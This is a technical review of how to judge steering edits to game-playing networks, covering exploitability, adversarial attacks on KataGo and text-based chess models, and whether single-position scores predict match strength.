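Here π is the fixed player, S(σ, π) is the average match score of opponent σ against it, and S\* is the most an opponent can score against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play means choosing each move a third of the time. Every opponent then scores 50% on average, so S\* is 50%. If an edit shifts the player to 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, the player still scores 50% against an opponent who chooses uniformly, because uniform play averages 50% against any strategy. But an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for a score of 62.5%. Exploitability has risen from 0 to 12.5 percentage points. An opponent who counted moves would need about 50 rounds to have a good chance of noticing the extra rocks.

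The same edit can look like an improvement to a researcher who tests only against an opponent who always plays scissors. The edited player scores 62.5% against that opponent instead of 50%, a gain of 89 Elo.

### Why exact exploitability is no use in chess and Go

Finding an exact best response can require going through every decision point in the game, and Go has about 10^170 of them. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes this search as barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about 10^14 decision points.

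Even if someone could compute an imperfect chess player's exploitability, we would learn little from it. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong player that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a player that always resigns. An opponent who knows the line can repeat it in every game. If perfect chess is a draw, as most experts believe, and a player always chooses the same move in the same position, its exploitability with each colour is either zero, if nobody can beat it, or half a point, if somebody can. An edit could make such a player far easier to beat without changing its exploitability.

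A more informative measure is how hard it is to find a winning strategy. Once one player is frozen, learning to beat it is an ordinary learning problem, so a researcher can train a network to do so and record how much training that takes. The trained attacker's score is a lower bound on what the best possible opponent would score. In the 2022 version of the paper, Timbers, Bard and colleagues compared two strategies for a small poker game, one that always folds and one that roughly approximates perfect play. Their exact exploitabilities are almost equal, at 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the second.

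The attacker searches ahead with its own policy and value networks, much like AlphaZero, but takes the opponent's replies from the frozen player's policy. Timbers and colleagues tested it in seven small games where the exact answer is known, against strategies they had deliberately left imperfect, and it found about 95% or more of the available gain. This check is not possible in Go, where the exact answer is unknown.

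### When an attack fails

In chess, the 2020 attack beat an AlphaZero-style player saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed to beat versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of learning signal. The attacker started from random weights and never won a game, so it had no wins to learn from.

The frozen player was not especially strong. With search, it could beat Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so a stronger setting would probably have been a better attacker than the trained one. The trained attacker's failure shows only that one training method, with one budget, didn't find a weakness.

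In Go, estimates of how often an attacker can win depended heavily on how it was trained. Timbers and colleagues first trained an attacker directly against players using 800 simulations (lines of search) per move, and it won roughly 20% of games against one AlphaZero-style player and 40% against another. They then started the attacker against a player with one simulation per move and raised the number in stages, which brought the win rate to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* interprets their results as 90% against a player without search and 65% at 800 simulations, but the first estimates were far too low on either reading.

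When an attack succeeds, the games also need to be checked to see how the attacker won. In the 2020 Go experiments, the attacker won by exploiting how computer Go counts dead stones, which human players would have removed from the board before scoring. The frozen player made a real mistake under the rules used, but its loss is little evidence of how well it fights for territory.

### Beating KataGo

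*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the best-known attack on a strong player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see or change its weights. Their attacker played thousands of games against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker trained first against old, weak versions of KataGo to get past the early stage of losing every game. It also learned from lost games by predicting details such as who would own each point on the board.

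The first attack took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of the estimated computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring. Once a simple rule limited when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. It cost about 2,223 GPU-days, which they put at 14% of KataGo's training (a later estimate gives 10%). It also beat KataGo with the passing rule switched off. The table gives KataGo's search in visits, the number of lines it examines before each move:

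| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million, it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games, but KataGo clearly does better at these visit counts than at 4,096. More search helps, but it is too slow to be a practical defence.

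The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and its prediction often changes only one move before the capture. An amateur in KataGo's place could save the game by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

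The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so the results are non-transitive. People can also learn its strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

The weakness also shows up in KataGo's activations. The researchers took a position with a ring and changed one stone to break it. The network's activations for the two positions were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A later KataGo network, trained on ring positions, differed from the original in mostly the same channels when both received the intact ring.

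The comparison alone doesn't show that those channels cause the mistake, because a network can represent something without using it to choose a move. A researcher could test this with steering, by adding the difference at layer 26 while KataGo plays and checking whether the attacker wins less often. Even a vector that stopped this attacker might not stop the next one, judging by earlier attempts by KataGo's developer and others to fix the weakness through training.

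### Defences against one attacker and against the next

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions in which the ring attack was under way as the starting points for some of the program's training games, at first 0.08% of them. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

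Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two further defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

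In the table below, the second column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's, and the last three give the attacker's win rate at different defender visit counts. A dash means Tseng and colleagues' main results don't include that setting.

| Defender and type of attack | Computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
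| KataGo, December 2023, ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Arms race, final attacker, ring | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Arms race, new attacker, ring | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer, ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

Every defence failed against a newly trained attacker. Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in size and shape that matter little to a human. The exception is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions.

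The defences did make attacks harder. Against the arms-race network, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, a much steeper fall than against the original KataGo. The transformer's figure of 467% overstates its resistance, because the transformer was trained only briefly and most of the attacker's total was inherited from the original attack. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself.

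The arms-race network was also weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play, losing 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo. That match score doesn't reflect its improvement against the original ring attacker, which could no longer beat it reliably.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying problem, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore the positions where it goes wrong. They also mention another group's hybrid of the two network designs, which handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but was still vulnerable. No later published defence seems to have withstood newly trained attackers in Go, though recent KataGo networks may well do better than the ones Tseng and colleagues tested.

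### A cheaper attack on chess models

Training an attacker can take thousands of GPU-days, but some methods don't require it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, called MADRID, that searches for situations in which a player does badly. There is an even simpler method for chess models that read games as text.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, look for legal sequences of moves that make a model reply with an illegal one. The attacker plays White. For each legal move available, it checks which illegal reply the model would then consider most likely, and it plays the move that makes this probability highest:

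move = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of P(b | game so far, a) ].

The attacker does no learning and looks only one reply ahead. Like the KataGo attacker, it needs to query the network but doesn't need to see the weights. The model always plays its most probable move, and the attack succeeds if that move is ever illegal.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on six collections of games and tested each from 1,000 openings. Against models trained on random legal games, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. A model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, a collection that Karvonen also used, held up better. Its results, in per cent of games with an illegal move, depended on the opening and on how White chose its moves:

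| Opening | White plays the model's own top legal move | White plays at random | White attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 29 | 11 | 39 |
| 20 random moves | 20 | 24 | 67 |
| 40 random moves | 24 | 36 | 79 |
| 60 random moves | 35 | 50 | 86 |

On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections predict a legal move at least 99.75% of the time. When games start from familiar openings, the attack raises the Lichess model's failure rate by only ten percentage points over its rate without a hostile opponent. When they start after 60 random moves, the increase is about 50 points. The model's knowledge of the rules therefore has large gaps, but an opponent can expose most of them only in unfamiliar positions.

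Balogh and Jelasity let these games run long, and many of their models became much less reliable in games longer than any in the training data, so some failures may come from the length of the game instead of the position. The test also measures only legality, so a model could pass it and still lose every game. A program that restricts the model to legal moves would prevent the attack from working. A researcher could adapt the test by having White try to provoke blunders, as judged by an engine, instead of illegal replies, though this would take much more computation.

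Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack on the model's record of the board, choosing moves that made a probe misread the position as badly as possible. Against the Lichess model, this worked 6% of the time from familiar openings, compared with 11% for random moves. They conclude that the board record the probe reads has little influence on the model's moves. That seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, which changed a model's moves by altering its board record. But Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, and the network may have finished using it by then, so both results could be right.

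### What a steering vector gives an opponent

None of these attacks involved a steered player, so applying them to steering is an inference. A vector added with the same strength at every turn always pushes the network in the same direction, and an opponent who plays the edited player many times can learn what that push does. Sandmann and colleagues' best vector makes Leela put less weight on reducing the threats it faces. Against a weak engine that defends badly, the extra aggression might win more games. An opponent that had learned of this weakness could prepare threats that Leela needs to answer and take advantage when it doesn't.

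A Go player can beat another in direct play and still be easier to exploit. Timbers and colleagues compared two players that differed only in how their value heads were trained. One beat the other in about 77% of games, a lead of 207 Elo, but lost 40% of its games to a trained attacker, while the weaker player lost 20%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the change was made in training, not by steering, and a better attack might have reversed the order of the loss rates.

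There is also a good argument that steering adds no special weakness. The unedited network is also fixed and has its own biases, and an attacker beat unsteered KataGo in 97% of games. Adding a constant vector makes a player more exploitable only if its new habits are easier to exploit than its old ones. It could also make the player less exploitable by disrupting a habit the attacker relied on.

No one appears to have measured this. The steered models of Karvonen and HaileyStormC played only against existing engines.

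To measure how easily an opponent can learn to beat the edited player, a researcher would have to train separate attackers against the edited and unedited players, with the same method and budget and several runs each, and compare how much training each needs to reach, say, a 75% win rate. Reusing an attacker trained against the unedited player would be a mistake, since it might fail only because the edit changed a few moves it depended on. Similarly, the original KataGo attacker failed against KataGo's improved network until the attacker was trained further.

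The comparison also needs a control for overall strength, because an edit that weakens the player overall will let attackers beat it sooner even if it has no particular habit to exploit. The researcher could weaken a copy of the unedited player by the same amount in another way, such as occasional random moves, and attack that copy too. It would also help to play the successful attackers against ordinary opponents, to check whether they are just good at the game. An attacker that beats the edited player but loses to much weaker ones has found a specific weakness.

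Steering also offers a way around the problem that stopped the chess attack. The researcher could first train the attacker against the player steered with a harmful vector at high strength, which would make the player lose often enough for the attacker to learn. The researcher could then change the strength step by step until it reaches the setting under test.

Balogh and Jelasity's method would be an easy place to start with Karvonen's models, because it needs no training. Running it from random openings with and without the skill vector would also help explain his largest result. If the vector made illegal moves much harder to provoke, it probably improves how well the model tracks the position, not just its estimate of the players' skill.

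## How well do one-position scores predict playing strength?

If scores on fixed positions predicted match results, a researcher could steer a network, score its moves in a few thousand positions and skip the games, which take much more computation. Nobody seems to have checked this for steered networks, but several researchers have scored unsteered networks both ways. In the clearest case, a study of Othello, the two scores mostly agree.

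### Othello networks that copy human moves

In *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017) trained networks to predict human moves from the board, using records of 119,339 tournament games between people. To play, each network makes the legal move to which it assigns the highest probability, without looking ahead. Its accuracy is how often its predicted move matches the human's in positions not used for training.

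The networks then played 13 older programs that look one move ahead, and also Edax, a strong open-source program, limited to the same depth. Each match used 1,000 openings, played once with each colour.

Between 57% and 64% accuracy, each extra point went with 1.7 more points of match score against the 13 programs and 3.4 more against Edax. Liskowski and colleagues report that straight lines fit these results almost perfectly, with r² values of 0.997 and 0.999. (r² is the share of the variation in match scores that the line accounts for.)

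Those values look too high. WideNet and DenseNet had accuracies of 62.2% and 61.9%, but WideNet scored 88.1% against Edax and DenseNet only 79.0%. A line that rises by 3.4 points per point of accuracy cannot pass close to both. For the 17 networks with a published accuracy and a published score against the 13 programs, r² is about 0.94, which is still a strong relationship. The scores range from 77.9% to 96.7%, and a network's score is typically within about 1.5 points of the line.

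Accuracy is much less useful for choosing among the best networks. Among the top five, r² falls to about 0.6 against the 13 programs and 0.5 against Edax, although five networks are too few for a precise estimate. WideNet and DenseNet differ by about 118 Elo against Edax, far too much to be luck over 2,000 games each, but their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points.

The most accurate player averaged the outputs of ten networks. It reached 64.0% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for the best single network, but the two had nearly the same match scores. Liskowski and colleagues suggest that extra accuracy may stop helping at about 63%, though they accept that this player could be an outlier.

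The overall correlation is strong in large part because the networks differed in number of layers and amount of training data. More layers and more training examples tend to improve a network's choices in all sorts of positions at once, so almost any sensible score would have risen along with playing strength.

Average accuracy also gives every move the same weight. The best single network was about equally accurate throughout the game, except in the opening, where it did worse. Liskowski and colleagues let Edax, looking five moves ahead, take over from the network for one quarter of the game at a time. The match score rose more when Edax played a late quarter than an early one, which shows that equal accuracy in two stages doesn't mean equal room for improvement. The network's late moves were not necessarily unusually bad, since Edax can often calculate the end of the game exactly.

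### When the reference move is a human's

The relationship breaks down when the comparison includes a player that didn't learn from human games. Liskowski and colleagues measured how often Edax chose the human's move at different search depths, and matched it against their best single network, which has an accuracy of 62.7%:

| Edax's search depth | Edax's agreement with human moves | Network's score against Edax |
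|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 59.7% | 10.3% |

At depth 3, Edax chooses the human move about as often as the weakest of the 17 networks, yet it beats the best single network by about 110 Elo. Searching to depth 5 instead of depth 4 adds about 130 Elo to its lead but doesn't change how often it chooses the human move. Edax finds good moves that people don't play, and a score based on human moves counts them as errors.

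Leela and Stockfish would easily beat Maia, but they are worse at predicting what people play, so Maia's developers trained a separate model for that. Since Maia has to predict people's blunders too, matching more of their moves needn't make it a stronger player.

One likely reason that matching human moves correlated with playing strength in Othello is that the games came from tournament players, whose moves are usually sensible. Another is that people's mistakes vary more than their good moves do. If six players out of ten find the right move and the other four each make a different mistake, a network that plays the most common choice will do better than the typical player it learned from. If most of the players made the same mistake, matching their moves would be a poor sign of strength.

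### Engine agreement, puzzles and ratings

An engine's preferred move is a better reference for strength. Ruoss and colleagues compared three sizes of their chess network, all trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The largest chose Stockfish's top move most often, solved the most puzzles, and earned the highest rating in a tournament between programs, about 2300 compared with roughly 2000 for the smallest.

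Its ranking of all the legal moves was also the closest to Stockfish's. The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of moves at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The largest network reached only about 0.3, although it picked Stockfish's top move in a little under 70% of positions. A player with a low τ can still be strong, because if it always plays its first choice, it never has to decide which of two bad moves is worse.

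The same puzzle score can correspond to different playing strengths in different kinds of network. Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela on the same 10,000 puzzles and put their ratings on the same scale. Leela's policy network solved 88.6% and was rated 2268 ± 25. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved about 95% but had almost the same rating. Leela's cautious play may explain some of this difference, since it probably hurts puzzle scores more than results in ordinary games.

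It isn't clear which rating a one-position score should predict, because a network can have different ratings against different opponents, and a single score can't match them all. On Lichess, the largest network rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

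### Stopping Leela at an earlier layer

Sandmann and colleagues come closest to scoring the same altered network by both whole games and single moves. They used the logit lens, the method that had revealed the forgotten puzzles. It sets the contributions of all layers after a given one to zero, though those layers still rescale the activations before they go to the normal policy head.

The logit lens turns one trained network into a series of different players without retraining, so it allows the kind of comparison that a steering study would need. It differs from steering in that it removes whole stages of the computation by stopping early, rather than pushing the activations in a chosen direction.

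In one tournament, these players always played their top move. In another, with five times as many games, they sampled moves from their probabilities. They also played as bots on Lichess. Their ratings included these:

| Leela stopped after | Top move | Sampled moves | Lichess blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 351 | 46 | 545 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 810 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 872 | 860 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1065 | 1205 |
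| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1119 | 1482 |
| Full network | 2268 | 1367 | 2099 |

The solve rate on the general puzzle set predicts the broad pattern of the ratings across layers. Both rise through the early layers, more slowly through the middle layers, and steeply at the end.

Ranking agreement would have been a much worse guide to playing strength. In 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the full network's. Kendall's τ stayed low until around layer 12, although the rating in the top-move tournament had already risen by 766 points by layer 11. The order of hopeless moves can't explain the low τ, because the result was nearly the same when the researchers counted only moves that reached the top five at some layer. In the same positions, the probability given to the full network's top move rose fairly steadily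 after the first few layers.

### How the choice of puzzles reverses the result

Leela stopped at layer 13, its second-to-last layer, finds the first move in 43.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while the full network finds it in none. By that score, removing the last layer looks like a large improvement.

In games, removing it lowers the rating by 598 points in the top-move tournament and by 248 when the players sample their moves. The drop is probably smaller with sampling because both players then make random bad moves, which decide more of the games. On Lichess the rating also falls, by 600 points in rapid games, 617 in blitz and 684 in bullet, the fastest games. These figures are rougher because the bots played only other bots and often met the same opponents in similar games.

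Sandmann and colleagues count a puzzle as forgotten only if an earlier layer gets the first move right and the full network gets it wrong, so the set of forgotten puzzles favours stopping at an earlier layer. Even a much weaker player would solve some of these puzzles if it made different mistakes from the full network.

The opposite selection gives the opposite result. The researchers also had 23,601 similar puzzles that the full network solves. There, the full network finds the first move every time, again by construction, while the version stopped at layer 13 finds it in 76.7%. In a mixture of the two sets with a share f of forgotten puzzles, the shortened network's lead in accuracy would be

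0.437f − 0.233(1 − f).

The full network falls behind only if more than about 35% of the puzzles are forgotten ones. When we combine the two sets, the share is 27%, and the full network leads 73% to 68%. The share is much smaller in the general set, where the published steering results imply that only about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles are forgotten.

A finer score doesn't remove the problem. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on every puzzle and compared its visit counts with each network's move probabilities. The shortened network's probabilities were closer to the visit counts in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles but in only 7.3% of the solved ones.

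The forgotten puzzles are still useful for studying why the last layer goes wrong, but a score of 43.7% against zero is not evidence that the shortened network plays better chess.

Search complicates the comparison further. The researchers gave Leela's search engine the move probabilities from either the full network or layer 13, and kept the full network's value forecasts in both cases. The share of puzzles in which the engine played the right first move was as follows:

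| Positions searched | Forgotten: full | Forgotten: layer 13 | Solved: full | Solved: layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

On the two sets combined, the full network leads without search. With only eight positions searched, the layer 13 version leads by 92% to 88%, because search corrects most of that version's errors on the solved puzzles but leaves many of the full network's errors on the forgotten ones. By 2,048 positions, the two are practically equal. The order could also change in games, but no one has published matches between the two with search. A 600 Elo difference without search is not enough to predict how they would compare with search.

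### When a lower loss picked a weaker network

While training his chess program, Braun found that a one-position score disagreed seriously with match results. The score was the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, measured over stored positions. He trained a larger network alongside the one in use, and the program was supposed to switch to the larger network once its loss was low enough.

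The new, larger network was about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced and would be expected to score only about 17% against it. Its low loss partly reflected longer training on the same stored positions. Braun changed the rule for switching networks, and a new network now has to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches against the current one.

Held-out positions, like those in the steering tests on Leela and Maia-2, would have prevented part of this error.

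Braun also tried to save computing time in self-play by searching some positions less than others. Using about the same computation on average, the adaptive method produced move preferences that agreed better with a very deep search, but networks trained on them ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker than comparable networks. His explanation is that positions where a short search already agrees with a deep one may teach the network little. This case resembles steering less closely, because the agreement score measured the training examples, not the finished player's moves.

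The scores did agree for one of the project's policy head designs. It fitted recorded moves less well than the standard design in a short test, and the network that used it in self-play learned more slowly and played worse. But in an earlier training run, playing strength kept improving after accuracy on a fixed set of positions had largely levelled off. Braun ran most of these component tests only once, so individual results could depend on chance differences in training.

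His results for smaller networks also show that a single score for a network without search can't predict a single strength gap. One smaller network, which learned from a larger one, trailed it by 176 Elo when each searched 25 times per move and by 258 Elo when each searched 250 times. A prediction of match strength therefore has to specify the search budget.

### What this means for a steering edit

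One-position scores and match results agree best when the players learned the same task in similar ways, differ a lot in quality, and are scored on positions that weren't selected for the players' mistakes. The Othello networks meet these conditions, and the three sizes of Ruoss and colleagues' network roughly do too. Even then, a small difference in accuracy often doesn't show which player is stronger.

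Training adjusts all of a network's weights over a huge variety of positions, whereas a researcher typically picks a steering vector, layer and strength because they score well on a particular set of positions. The resulting gain may be real but limited to similar positions.

Applying the trained networks' pattern to an edit could be misleading, as Leela's puzzle result shows. Steering raised the solve rate by 3.8 points. Among Ruoss and colleagues' networks, a gain of that size would correspond to well over 100 Elo. But steering gave Leela no new knowledge of ordinary positions, and unsteered Leela already plays about as well as a network that solves more puzzles than steered Leela does. Steering could have raised Leela's rating, lowered it or left it unchanged.

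A better one-position test would use a random sample of positions from whole games, including some of the steered player's own. The player would choose its moves as it does in a match, including any search, and an engine would measure how much each move worsens its position. This is an inference from the cases above, since no one seems to have tested whether such a score predicts steered players' match results.

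A researcher could test this fairly easily by taking one vector at ten or so steering strengths, scoring each version on the sample, and playing a long match with each. If the one-position scores and the match results rank the steering strengths in nearly the same order, the one-position score could replace most of the matches for similar vectors. At the speed of Badanin's matches, the test might take only an hour or two for a small network without search.

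Until someone does this, one-position tests are more useful for rejecting edits than for approving them. If an edited player gives away much more than the original in ordinary positions, it will probably lose more games, so there is little reason to run a match.

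## Why can an edit that works in one position fail over a game?

An edit changes a match score only through the moves it changes. The size of the effect depends on how much each of those moves gains or loses, and on how often the edited player reaches the positions where it makes them. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that relates these two quantities to the overall change in score. The identity covers any decision problem with rewards along the way, but is simpler for a board game against a fixed opponent.

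### What a changed move costs

Let V(s) be the average score of the unedited player when it plays on from position s, with itself to move. Let Q(s, a) be its average score if it plays move a in that position and then chooses the rest of its moves as usual. The advantage of the move is

Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An advantage of −0.1 means playing this move once lowers the score by a tenth of a point on average. If the unedited player always makes the same move in a given position, that move has an advantage of zero.

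Now suppose the edited player plays a game. On its turns it faces positions s₀, s₁, …, s_{T−1}, and at the end it scores z. If we write V(s_T) for z, then

z − V(s₀) = Σ [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)], added over all its turns,

because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Averaging over many games simplifies each bracket. After the edited player makes move a_t, the opponent replies, and the average of V(s_{t+1}) over the possible replies is Q(s_t, a_t) by definition. Each bracket therefore averages to the advantage of the move, which gives

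edited player's score − unedited player's score = E[ Σ Adv(s_t, a_t) ].

The right side averages over games that the edited player plays. This identity, called the performance difference lemma, is exact for edits of any size. Kakade and Langford's formula has an extra factor because they give later rewards less weight, which isn't necessary in a game that ends.

A position has to include everything that affects the result or either player's next move. For a model that reads the game as text, that means the whole game record. Each advantage is calculated as if the unedited player took over after the changed move. The edited player actually carries on, but the sum includes any later change it makes as a separate term.

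A move can be the engine's first choice and still have a negative advantage for the unedited player. For example, a sacrifice might win only if three exact moves follow it. If the unedited player would miss the second, it would give up material and get nothing in return. An edit that makes the player choose the sacrifice but not the follow-up moves would pass a test on that one position and lose points in the game.

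### Two changed moves in forty

Like the lemma, move agreement with the unedited player averages over positions. But it counts every changed move as one error, no matter how much worse the move is, and it uses positions chosen beforehand.

Suppose the edited player makes 40 moves per game and agrees with the unedited player on 95% of them, so that two moves change. The effect on the match score depends almost entirely on what those two moves cost:

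| Agreement | Cost of the changed moves | Fall in match score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.002 points each | 0.004 |
| 95% | 0.002 and 0.5 | 0.502 |
| 95% | 0.002 each, but one costs 0.5 in every tenth game | 0.054 |
| 80% | 0.002 each | 0.016 |

A player that used to score 50% loses about 3 Elo in the first row. In the second row, it turns a level position into a lost one in every game and loses practically all of them. In the third row, it loses about 38 Elo, although the half-point mistake makes up only one move in 400. In the last row, it changes four times as many moves as in the others but loses only 11 Elo.

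*Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolved chess agents, has a small example of single-move and whole-game scores disagreeing. One of its baseline players changed only the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely moves more frequent as it rises. Agreement with Maia-2 peaked at 30.6% with a temperature of 0.5, while the win rate peaked at 10% with a temperature of 3. The study tested the unmodified baseline in only 30 games, and if it used as few for the others, 10% means three wins, so luck could explain the peak in win rate. A second result is harder to dismiss. When Maia-2 sampled its moves at a temperature of 1.5, its win rate against a copy that always played its top move fell from 50% to 5%. It sampled these moves from its own probabilities, but some were evidently bad enough to lose games.

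Agreement with a single reference move can also be too strict a measure. *When Search Teaches Style* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested networks for Go and Gomoku (five in a row) on positions that require a defence. Several defences were often equally good, so the tests accepted any move from a complete list of correct ones. Accepting every correct move would also improve a steering test, although it still wouldn't measure how much each wrong move harms the player's position.

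### A vector that stays on

A test on selected positions applies the edit only where it might help, but in a game a fixed vector acts on every turn. Suppose an edit gains 0.2 points in one position out of 50 and loses an average of 0.005 in each of the others. Over 40 turns, the gains add up to 0.16 on average and the losses to 0.196, so the player ends up slightly worse off. A test set made only of positions where the edit helps would show a large improvement.

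Sandmann and colleagues' vector did some harm even on puzzles, where conditions favoured it. Steered Leela solved 519 puzzles that unsteered Leela had missed, but it missed 129 that unsteered Leela had solved, which cancelled a quarter of the gains. If the vector had been switched on only where it helped, Leela would have solved nearly 94% of the puzzles instead of 92.5%.

Even among positions where an edit is wanted, the best strength varies. Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each board-belief edit, looking for one at which the model's moves were legal on the imaginary board. He succeeded about 98% of the time, compared with 90% to 92% when he used one strength throughout. Part of that difference is luck, since each position got several attempts. The higher rate also depends on checking the answer, which a player in a match can't do.

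Karvonen then tried a rule that needs no checking. If h is the activation vector, p the probe's direction for the piece, v the vector to subtract and t a target for the probe's reading, the strength is

s = (h · p − t) / (v · p).

This lowers the probe's reading to the same value in every position. A target of −10 worked well, but was consistently one or two percentage points worse than using a single fixed strength. So the right strength depends on more than how strongly the network represents the piece.

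Edits to Maia-2 may work less well in the opening. Jiao and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on positions from Lichess games, but left out the first ten plies (five moves by each side) and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Maia-2's own training used the same filter. A player that starts from the normal position therefore makes its first five moves with an autoencoder that was not trained on such positions. The reconstructed activations may be less accurate there, which could change moves for reasons unrelated to the concept. This is an inference, and switching on the edit after the fifth move would easily avoid the problem.

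### Drift into unfamiliar positions

A changed move also changes the positions that come next. Kakade and Langford show that this has little effect when the player uses the edit on only a small random share m of its turns. The change in score is then roughly m times the total advantage of the edited moves on the positions that the *unedited* player reaches. A test on fixed positions could then predict the match result if the positions came from the unedited player's games and the test measured how much each edited move changed the expected score.

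As m grows, so does the chance that the player has already left those positions. Kakade and Langford's proof also bounds the damage. Adapted to a game of 40 turns, it says the score can't fall if

G ≥ 2ε · Σ [1 − (1 − m)^t], added from t = 0 to 39,

where G is the total gain per game that the fixed positions predict, and ε is the largest average gain or loss from the edit in any position. If the predicted gain is 0.04 points and the edit could throw away half a point somewhere, this guarantees no harm only when the edit acts on fewer than about one turn in 19,500. The guarantee is useless in practice because it assumes that every deviation leads to the worst possible position. An actual steering vector acts on every turn, though, so nothing in the theory ensures that its effect on the old positions carries over.

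Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, studies the same problem. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out that the learner's actions affect its later inputs, which violates the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. If the learner errs with probability ε on the expert's positions, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, instead of the Tε one might expect.

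The argument is short. The learner has up to T chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where it could get every remaining step wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

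This formula applies when each step has a chance ε of switching the learner from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Over 40 steps, it gives 15.6 mistakes instead of 2 at an error rate of 5%, and 6.4 instead of 0.4 at an error rate of 1%.

The edited player corresponds to the imitator, and the unedited player to the expert. The analogy is imperfect because an imitator's deviations are all errors, while some of the edited player's may be improvements. Mistakes can also multiply, but a chess game is worth only one point, which limits the damage. If both players are deterministic, they follow the same path until they first disagree, and the chance that they disagree during a game is at most Tε. The match score therefore can't change by more than Tε.

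That limit is useful only if the players disagree very rarely. With 99.9% agreement over 40 turns, the score can change by at most 0.04 points per game, or about 28 Elo near an even score. With 95% agreement, the limit is two points per game, which rules out nothing because a game is worth only one point. Agreement must also be measured on positions from the unedited player's own games against the same opponent, not on puzzles.

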